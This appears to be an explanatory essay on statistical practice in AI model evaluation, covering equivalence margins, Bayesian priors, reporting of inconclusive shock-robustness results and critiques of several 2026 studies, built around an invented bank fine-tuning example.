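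Most published comparisons are probably too small to establish either a difference or equivalence between two models. Singh collected 1,707 benchmark comparisons between language models compressed to make them cheaper to run and their originals. About 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Even proven equivalence would not mean that the models behave alike. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

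### Who should set the margin, and when

The margin is a judgement about consequences, so the people responsible for those consequences should set it. If the bank expects to decide 1,000 loan applications during a crisis, a 5-point loss means about 50 more wrong decisions. The bank's managers can estimate what those would cost and whether the benefits in ordinary times would make up for them. The evaluator can explain how many cases each margin would require, but shouldn't widen the margin just because only sixty cases are available.

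Researchers often justify their margins in other ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and partly because annotators' scores typically differ by more. These are reasonable grounds for calling a difference hard to notice, but they would not help a bank, because a loss that is small compared with the usual variation in scores can still be expensive.

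*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. All 12 models count as equivalent across the two languages, although four show a statistically significant difference of up to 4.8 points. Both findings can hold because a large test can detect a difference too small to matter under the chosen margin. Someone who considered a 3-point difference important would interpret the same results differently.

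An equivalence margin can also be too wide for the question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points but also treats a 5-point effect as a sign of a preference. As the paper acknowledges, showing equivalence within that margin therefore does not rule out a preference effect at the threshold. The test also uses only three runs, which differ because of randomness on the provider's servers and are not independent samples.

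The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the results, since a small change in the margin can alter the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language-model designs by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Five of ten pairs are equivalent within a margin of 0.02 and all ten within 0.03, so anyone who chose between those margins afterwards could report either result.

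Singh found that none of 16 published claims of equivalence for compressed models stated a margin in advance. Ten gave no number, and the other six cited only a measured result. Singh's own audit shows how easily a margin can change after the fact. Singh set each source's margin to the largest difference it reported, which raised the number of claims with too few test cases from one to five. Singh later withdrew this analysis because no one had set those differences as a standard, and went back to the 2-point margin registered before the audit.

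### How probable is a shock gain?

A bank manager might want to know how likely it is that fine-tuning helped under shock. A Bayesian analysis gives this probability directly, but it requires a prior for the gain.

With a flat prior, which treats every gain as equally plausible, the estimated gain is 5 points with a standard deviation of 6.8, and the probability that the true gain is above zero is about 77%. That leaves about a 23% chance that there was no gain, which is too high to dismiss but doesn't justify claiming that there was none.

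A more sceptical evaluator might expect the gain to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. This prior gives a 95% probability to gains between about −10 and +10. To combine it with the data, the evaluator weights each source of information by its precision:

estimate = 5 × 25 / (25 + 46.8) = 1.7 points

Here 25 is the variance of the prior and 46.8 is the variance of the measured gain. The new standard deviation is 4.0 points, and the probability of a positive gain falls to about 67%.

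One objection is that the answer depends on what someone expected before seeing the results. Someone who expected fine-tuning to lower shock accuracy by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10, would end up with a 63% probability of a gain, compared with 88% for someone who expected half of the accuracy gain to carry over, with the same standard deviation. A flat prior isn't neutral either, because it makes a 40-point shock gain as plausible as a 4-point one, and if it is flat in percentage points, it is not flat in log-odds.

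The objection is right that a single probability can mislead, and an evaluator who picks the prior after seeing the data could choose one that favours the answer they want. But the prior is explicit, so readers can replace it with their own. Reasonable priors give answers from 63% to 88%, which shows how little evidence sixty cases provide. With 600 cases and the same percentages, the flat and sceptical priors would give 99% and 98%, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

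The carry-over claim has stronger support by this standard. With a flat prior, the probability that the shock gain is smaller than the accuracy gain is about 94%. If the prior for the difference is instead centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability is about 87%. The studies of fine-tuning also give some reason to expect a smaller gain under shock. The bank would be sensible to plan on losing part of the improvement in a crash, even though the test hasn't shown that this would happen.

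### When a null result is precise enough

A finding of no difference can be informative if the interval is narrow enough. As Burton writes in a blog post for Evidently Cochrane, a large body of evidence can justify the practical conclusion that a treatment doesn't work, because any remaining effect would be trivial.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, make a claim of this kind about language models. They tested whether an emotional story changes a decision that should follow fixed rules. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. The model should refuse the application whether it includes a desperate account of hardship or a dull passage about a botanical garden. The emotional story is a distraction rather than a shock, but the statistical problem is the same because Chun and Elkins want to show that the story has no important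 effect.

Chun and Elkins ran eight models on nine scenarios, with many repetitions, and compared 14,618 responses. Emotional stories changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. They had set a margin of 3 points either way, which they justify by comparison with tolerances in lending, hospital triage and grading. The interval lies well inside that margin, which is evidence that the average effect is small. They also changed the relevant facts in some prompts, such as raising the credit score above the limit, and the models responded correctly 82% of the time, so the null result doesn't come from models that never change their answers.

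Having only nine scenarios is a possible weakness, because thousands of responses to the same few scenarios are weak evidence about new ones. But if we treat each scenario's average shift as one observation, a t interval for the nine shifts runs from about −1.3 to +0.5 points, which is still inside the margin. This is only a rough check, because Chun and Elkins chose the scenarios and one of them, a medical case, shifted by −3.1 points.

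The supporting experiments are less convincing. Chun and Elkins varied the set-up in several ways, such as by removing the instruction to ignore the story, and they emphasise that all twelve intervals in their summary include zero. This shows only that they detected no effect. Just three of the intervals lie entirely within the 3-point margin, so the other nine do not rule out an effect larger than that.

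| Experiment | Average shift | 95% interval | Inside ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 | Yes |
| Same test with sampling randomness turned off | −0.1 | −2.3 to +2.1 | Yes |
| Added instruction to approve regardless | −0.3 | −2.9 to +2.4 | Yes |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 | No |
| Story mixed in with the facts, and no rule against using it | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 | No |
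| Scenarios with no clear right answer | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 | No |
| Model without instruction tuning | −2.1 | −17.6 to +13.9 | No |

Chun and Elkins state in their appendix that eight of ten experiments fall entirely within the margin, but this doesn't match the published intervals. They describe the result of the experiment that mixed the story in with the facts as within the margin, but only the average falls within it. The data are consistent with a shift of almost 6 points, twice the size of the shift they set out to rule out.

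Some of these intervals may be wider than necessary. The main one is almost exactly as wide as it would be if the emotional and neutral prompts were treated as unrelated samples. Chun and Elkins report that decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, 88 in one direction and 106 in the other. A paired calculation from those counts gives an interval of about −0.7 to +0.1 points. Reanalysing the supporting experiments the same way might bring more of their intervals inside the margin without any new responses.

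The models are harder to judge individually. The interval for Claude Haiku 4.5 is −1.9 to +1.5 points in one table and −4.5 to +3.7 in another, so whether it meets the margin depends on which table is right. The interval for Mistral-7B, −4.5 to −0.5, excludes zero, but more of its responses were missing after neutral prompts than after emotional ones, which may have biased the result.

An additional experiment on immigration decisions found an average shift of +0.8 points, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1. This shift is statistically significant but small enough to count as negligible under the margin. However, one model, Llama-3-8B, shifted by 6.1 points, and its interval of +3.2 to +8.7 lies entirely outside the margin. An average across eight models can be negligible even when one of them has an effect that matters, so a bank would need the result for the model it plans to use.

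Chun and Elkins also report a *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With their preferred prior, the data fit no effect 18.7 times better than some effect, but this figure ranges from 6.2 to 62.5 depending on how wide a range of effects the prior allows. A wider prior makes the case for no effect look stronger because the alternative hypothesis then includes many large effects that fit the data poorly. The narrow interval around the main result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of prior.

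## How should an inconclusive robustness result be reported?

An evaluator with an inconclusive shock result should publish the estimate, its interval, and a statement of what the data rule out and what they leave open. The paragraph below does this for the invented example. It assumes the bank set two standards before the test: a model must get at least 70% of shock cases right to decide without a human check, and fine-tuning must not lower shock accuracy by 10 percentage points or more.

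> The results in this example are invented. The evaluators ran both the base model and the fine-tuned model on 60 ordinary cases and 60 separate shock cases. On ordinary cases, fine-tuning raised the number of right answers from 36 to 48, a gain of 20 percentage points (95% interval +7 to +33). The main measure was the gain on shock cases, where the number rose from 30 to 33, or 5 points (−8 to +18). This interval rules out a loss of 10 points, but a smaller loss, no change or a gain of up to 18 points is still possible. The difference in gains was 15 points (−4 to +34), so the test does not settle whether fine-tuning helped less under shock than on ordinary cases. The fine-tuned model got 55% of shock cases right (42% to 67%), which is below the required 70%. The intervals treat the cases as independent and apply only to this fine-tuned model.

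| Invented test | Cases (independent sources) | Right answers, base → fine-tuned | Gained / lost | Gain in points (standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 60 (60) | 36 → 48 | 15 / 3 | +20 (6.6) | +7 to +33 | 0.36 |
| Shock cases | 60 (60) | 30 → 33 | 10 / 7 | +5 (6.8) | −8 to +18 | 0.44 |
| Difference in gains | | | | 15 (9.5) | −4 to +34 | |

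The table adapts a layout that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed for comparing language models. The last column is the correlation between the two models' results on the same cases. With it, a reader who has only the two models' separate standard errors can work out the paired one:

SE of gain = √(SE_base² + SE_fine-tuned² − 2r × SE_base × SE_fine-tuned)

For the shock cases, the separate errors are 6.5 and 6.4 points and r is 0.44, which gives 6.8.

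An abstract can report the result in one sentence: "Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary cases by 20 points (+7 to +33), but its effect in shock scenarios is unresolved (+5 points, −8 to +18)."

### Three faulty versions

Fine-tuning raised accuracy under shock from 50% to 55%, a net gain of three cases, but the interval includes a loss of 8 points. Calling the model robust because of this gain would present an uncertain improvement as established and omit that the model missed the required 70%.

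Separate p-values for the accuracy gains on ordinary and shock cases don't test whether those gains differ. A more cautious evaluator might still write, "Fine-tuning improved accuracy significantly on ordinary cases (p = 0.008) but not on shock cases (p = 0.63), so the model is not robust." The interval for the difference in gains includes zero. The conclusion would be correct if "not robust" meant "below 70% under shock", but neither p-value is evidence that accuracy is below 70%.

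"Fine-tuning had no effect under shock (p = 0.63)" is not a safe conclusion, though it might sound like the safest of the three, because the data are compatible with a gain of 18 points. It is also wrong as a description of the sixty cases, since fine-tuning changed the result on 17 of them.

### What a reader needs to check the result

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Each model's result on every case | Readers can recompute the gains, try another interval and see which cases changed. |
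| Numbers of cases gained and lost | The interval depends on them. With 3 gained and none lost, the same 5-point gain would have an interval of about −1 to +11. |
| The interval method and the variation it covers | An interval from one run per case leaves out changes between runs and between training seeds. |
| The number of independent sources | Sixty variants of twelve templates carry less information than sixty separate cases. |
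| How the evaluators chose the shock cases | Cases picked because one model had failed on them would make that model look worse than it is. |
| The main measure and margin, and when the evaluators fixed them | Someone who has seen the results can pick the measure or margin that gives the answer they want. |
| Results for every shock subset that the evaluators examined | The best or worst of several small subsets is often extreme by chance. |

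The number of sources can matter a lot, as in Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the grouping of questions by passage, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Ignoring the grouping would have made the score look about three times as precise as it was.

Raw counts also help readers catch errors. In Miller's invented comparison of two models, one model scores 87.7% on a coding test in the first table and 86.7% in the next. Only the lower figure fits the stated difference of −3.1 points. Readers could have worked out which score was correct if the number of right answers had been reported.

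Existing guidelines include most of these items. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies of medical prediction models. Under it, researchers should identify how the test data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs, which for a shock test means stating exactly what the shock changed. They should also justify the number of cases. In the invented example, they might explain that only sixty shock cases existed, enough to detect a gain of about 18 points but not one of 5. They should also say where readers can find the study's protocol, or state that they didn't prepare one. The checklist sets a minimum for reporting, so a badly designed test could satisfy every item.

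*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models (2026)* includes a checklist for machine-learning papers. Under the checklist, authors should explain which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. They should also avoid symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

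Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beside a score, but Arawjo prefers intervals because standard errors assume a normal curve and encourage overconfidence. With sixty cases, both are worth reporting. The interval is easier to read correctly, and the standard error lets readers combine results, as in the calculation of the difference in gains.

According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals to quantify uncertainty, but such guidance often doesn't recommend a method. Even reporting confidence intervals would change current practice. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

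When a test has a margin, medical researchers can follow an extension of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials. EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced the current version. The extension suggests a figure showing the confidence interval and the margin. For the invented shock gain, this would be a bar from −8 to +18 with vertical lines at −10 and 0, so a reader could see that the bar stays above the margin but crosses zero.

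### Several shock subsets

If the overall result is unclear, an evaluator will naturally want to look at each kind of shock separately, but large gains or losses are then likely to appear by chance. Suppose the sixty shock cases include ten of each of six kinds, and fine-tuning doesn't affect accuracy on any of them. If the two models disagree as often as they did in the invented test, each kind has about an 18% chance of showing a gain of at least 20 points. The chance of such a gain in at least one of the six kinds is about 70%, and the chance of a loss that large is the same.

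An evaluator who published only the best of the six subsets could therefore claim, more often than not, that the whole accuracy gain had carried over to some kind of shock, and one who published only the worst could claim serious harm. Readers can discount such a result only if they know that five others were left out.

The evaluator can also widen the intervals. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens them enough that, about 95% of the time, every interval in the group contains its true value. With six subsets, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.1%, and its margin grows from 1.96 to 2.63 standard errors. With ten cases per subset, the margin would be roughly 44 points either way instead of 33. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is poor with so few cases. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report statistics for fewer than 15. The evaluator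 should describe results from subsets of ten as suggestions for what to test next.

If one kind of shock matters most to the bank, the evaluator should name it as the main subset before the test and collect more cases of that kind.

### Disputes over "significant" and after-the-fact power

The model paragraph doesn't use the word "significant", and some statisticians want to abandon the word altogether. In 2019, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane published a comment in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories, calling on researchers to stop dividing results into significant and non-significant. They would keep p-values but drop the dividing line, partly because people so often take "non-significant" to mean "no effect". John Ioannidis replied that without a fixed threshold, researchers would find it easier to claim whatever they had hoped to find.

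Both arguments have merit for a small shock test. Calling the shock gain "non-significant" adds no information to the interval and invites the mistaken conclusion that there was no effect. But an evaluator with no rule could call an interval of −8 to +18 "encouraging" or "worrying" to suit the client. The bank's margin addresses Ioannidis's concern better than a p-value threshold would, because the bank set it in advance and it reflects the consequences of a loss. Evaluators may still have to report p-values because many journals expect them, which is why Arawjo's software supports them.

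Observed power, which is calculated by treating the observed gain as the true one, only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and less significant results always have less. For the invented shock gain, it is about 11%. Evaluators are often tempted to calculate this figure after an unclear result, but it doesn't explain why the test found nothing.

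Observed power can also mislead when people cite high power as a reason to treat a non-significant result as good evidence of no effect. Suppose the invented shock gain had been 12 points instead of 5, with the same standard error. Its p-value would be 0.08 and its observed power about 42%. By that reasoning, the 12-point gain would be better evidence of no effect than the 5-point gain, because its observed power is higher. Hoenig and Heisey criticised this use of observed power in 2001, as Kotawala notes.

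Statistical power is useful when the evaluator calculates it for an effect chosen in advance. Miller recommends doing this before a test, to decide whether it is worth running. Afterwards, the confidence interval shows which effects remain possible. Readers can judge how much larger the next test should be from the number of cases needed to detect the smallest gain that matters.

### A laboratory trial with very few successes

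*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an inconclusive result of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The main outcome was completing three laboratory tasks, which matter for biosecurity because they resemble steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

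The abstract accurately reports "no significant difference" in the main outcome, then concludes that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That is a fair description of the nine successes observed, but it is too strong as a claim about the models' effect, because the interval includes a completion rate more than two and a half times as high with the models as without them. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. The interval therefore doesn't rule out a relative effect as large as the one they designed the trial to detect.

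The abstract also describes "a modest performance benefit", based mainly on analyses that pool evidence across tasks. One of these estimates that access to the models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. "Possible benefit" would be a better description, because the interval includes both a 26% reduction and increases too large to call modest. The wording in the main text is more careful: it describes the estimate for the core tasks as "positive but uncertain".

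Other results also offer some evidence of a benefit. People with the models did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps, though the steps are not independent, since participants had to complete earlier ones to reach later ones. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the p-value was 0.025. Hong and colleagues report both results and put the one for all participants in the abstract, which is the right choice because attendance could depend on how well someone is doing.

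In other respects, the reporting is a good example. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial and label the pooled analysis as post hoc. They disclose that they lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial ended but before they knew who had used the models. They also sensibly calculate power for a doubling or tripling of the odds of success rather than for the observed effect. Given the low success rate without the models, they find about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

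A more accurate conclusion would be: "The trial did not resolve whether mid-2025 language models help novices complete the full sequence; the results are compatible with either a large reduction or a more than twofold increase in completion." The date belongs in the sentence because newer models may have a different effect.

### A ranking based on 48 cases

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on scenarios that require them to find and apply several rules. In 48 of the scenarios, all the rules come from one type of document, such as contracts, and in another 48 they come from several types. A separate language model graded each answer out of 100.

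GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the single-source scenarios (53.8), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest on the mixed ones (50.3). Yu and colleagues resampled the 48 scenarios 20,000 times, keeping the models' scores on each scenario together, to get paired intervals for each leader's advantage. In both settings, the leader was clearly ahead of eight of its ten rivals but not of the other two.

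| Leader and rival | Scenarios | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 | Single-source | 5.7 | −3.6 to +15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 over Claude Opus 4.6 | Single-source | 5.6 | −5.0 to +16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4 | Mixed | 7.7 | −1.2 to +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.5 | Mixed | 4.1 | −3.9 to +12.2 |

These intervals are in an appendix. The main text states only that bootstrap analyses confirm that the scores are "stable under resampling", which does not match the intervals. The interval for GPT-5.5's single-source score runs from 44.4 to 63.3, and resampling could easily change which model comes first. It is accurate to say that GPT-5.5 got the highest score on these scenarios, but readers also need to know that the order of the top three models is unresolved.

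In the appendix, the bootstrap averages differ from the original scores by at most 0.43 points. This is not evidence that the scores are stable, because the average of many redraws is always close to the original score, however uncertain that score is. For all 22 scores in the appendix's table (11 models in two settings), the reported bootstrap mean is also the midpoint of the interval, so the small differences probably reflect slightly lopsided intervals rather than how much the scores vary.

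The two settings resemble ordinary and shock cases because they use different scenarios and the leading model changes between them. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.8 points in one and trails it by 3.9 in the other, a difference of 9.6 points before rounding. The same calculation used for the difference in gains gives an interval of about −4 to +23 for this difference. The reversal may therefore be chance, and recommending one model for single-source rules and the other for mixed ones would be premature.

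The grading adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. Yu and colleagues had people regrade 48 answers from each of five models, and the correlations with the automatic grades ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on a language model's grades without a correction, even when they agree well with human grades, because the grader may consistently favour one model's style. The correction estimates this bias from a sample of human grades. The regraded answers could form part of that sample, provided the analysis accounts for Yu and colleagues having selected them by score. The bank in the invented example avoids this problem because each of its cases has one right answer.

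### What to do while the result is unresolved

The most direct response is to test more shock cases, but the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose fine-tuning makes no difference, and the evaluator adds sixty cases at a time, tests after every batch and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false finding grows from 5% at the first test to about 14% by the fifth. If the evaluator plans five tests in advance and requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time, the overall chance stays at 5%. Kotawala also tried a boundary that remains valid however often someone checks the results. It roughly doubled the threshold and left one more gap between leading models unresolved on the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

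If nobody set a rule before the first sixty cases, the safest approach is to analyse the new cases as a separate test and publish both results. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 points, the bank would need about 175 new cases if the true shock gain is 5 points, or about 700 if it is zero.

When no more crash records exist, the evaluator can at least run both models several times on each case. Miller calculates that in a hypothetical test of 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. That example assumes that much of the variation comes from randomness in the models' answers, so rerunning models that answer the same way every time would not help.

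Evaluators can also pool studies. If four banks each tested sixty different shock cases and found an average shock gain of 5 points, the combined interval would be about −2 to +12. The evaluators would have to include every bank that ran the test, not just those with interesting results. The combined interval would be too narrow if the effect of fine-tuning varied between banks, or if all four had taken their cases from the 2008 crash.

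The bank could also limit the fine-tuned model to the conditions in which it has shown a gain, using it in ordinary times and passing decisions to staff once interest rates rise by more than a set amount in a month. The base model would be a poor fallback, because it also missed the 70% requirement. This policy works only if the bank can recognise a shock quickly and has enough staff to take over.

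Monitoring can reveal a large fall in accuracy within a few cases. Suppose the bank raises an alarm if the model gets 12 or fewer of 20 consecutive decisions right. If the model's true accuracy were still 80%, any given set of 20 would trigger a false alarm about 3% of the time. If its accuracy had fallen to 55%, the alarm would sound about 75% of the time. But the bank may not learn for months whether a loan decision was right, and by then the crash could be over. The bank should also run the base model in the background on the same files, because the fine-tuned model's record alone can't show whether fine-tuning helped. This would add new paired cases from a real shock.

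### Burden of proof and the cost of errors

The bank may have to choose between the models before this work is finished. If its policy is to replace a model only on evidence that the new one is better, the unresolved shock gain is a reason to keep the base model for crises. If the fine-tuned model is already in use and the policy is to remove it only on evidence of harm, the same result is a reason to leave it in place. The evaluator should state which policy applies, because otherwise readers may think the choice was based on the data alone.

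The main outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't show that language models help laboratory beginners, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit either. A company therefore couldn't use it to advertise the models as an aid to beginners, and a government couldn't use it as assurance that the models don't help beginners with dangerous work.

When neither side bears a special burden of proof, the bank can compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose it has to use one of the models, with staff checking the decisions, and expects to make 1,000 decisions in a crisis. With a flat prior, the possible gains from fine-tuning, weighted by their probability, add about 59 right answers, and the possible losses remove about 9. The bank should then keep the base model only if it considers an extra wrong decision more than six times as bad as an extra right one is good. With the more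 sceptical prior, which expects a gain near zero, that threshold falls to about three.

How often crises occur matters too. If 50 of every 1,000 decisions fall in a crisis, then at the pessimistic end of both intervals the fine-tuned model would get about 66 more ordinary decisions right and 4 more crisis decisions wrong. A crisis error would have to cost about 17 times as much as an ordinary one to cancel the benefit. That is possible if many loans fail at once and threaten the bank, but the bank would then do better to use the fine-tuned model only in ordinary times than to abandon it.
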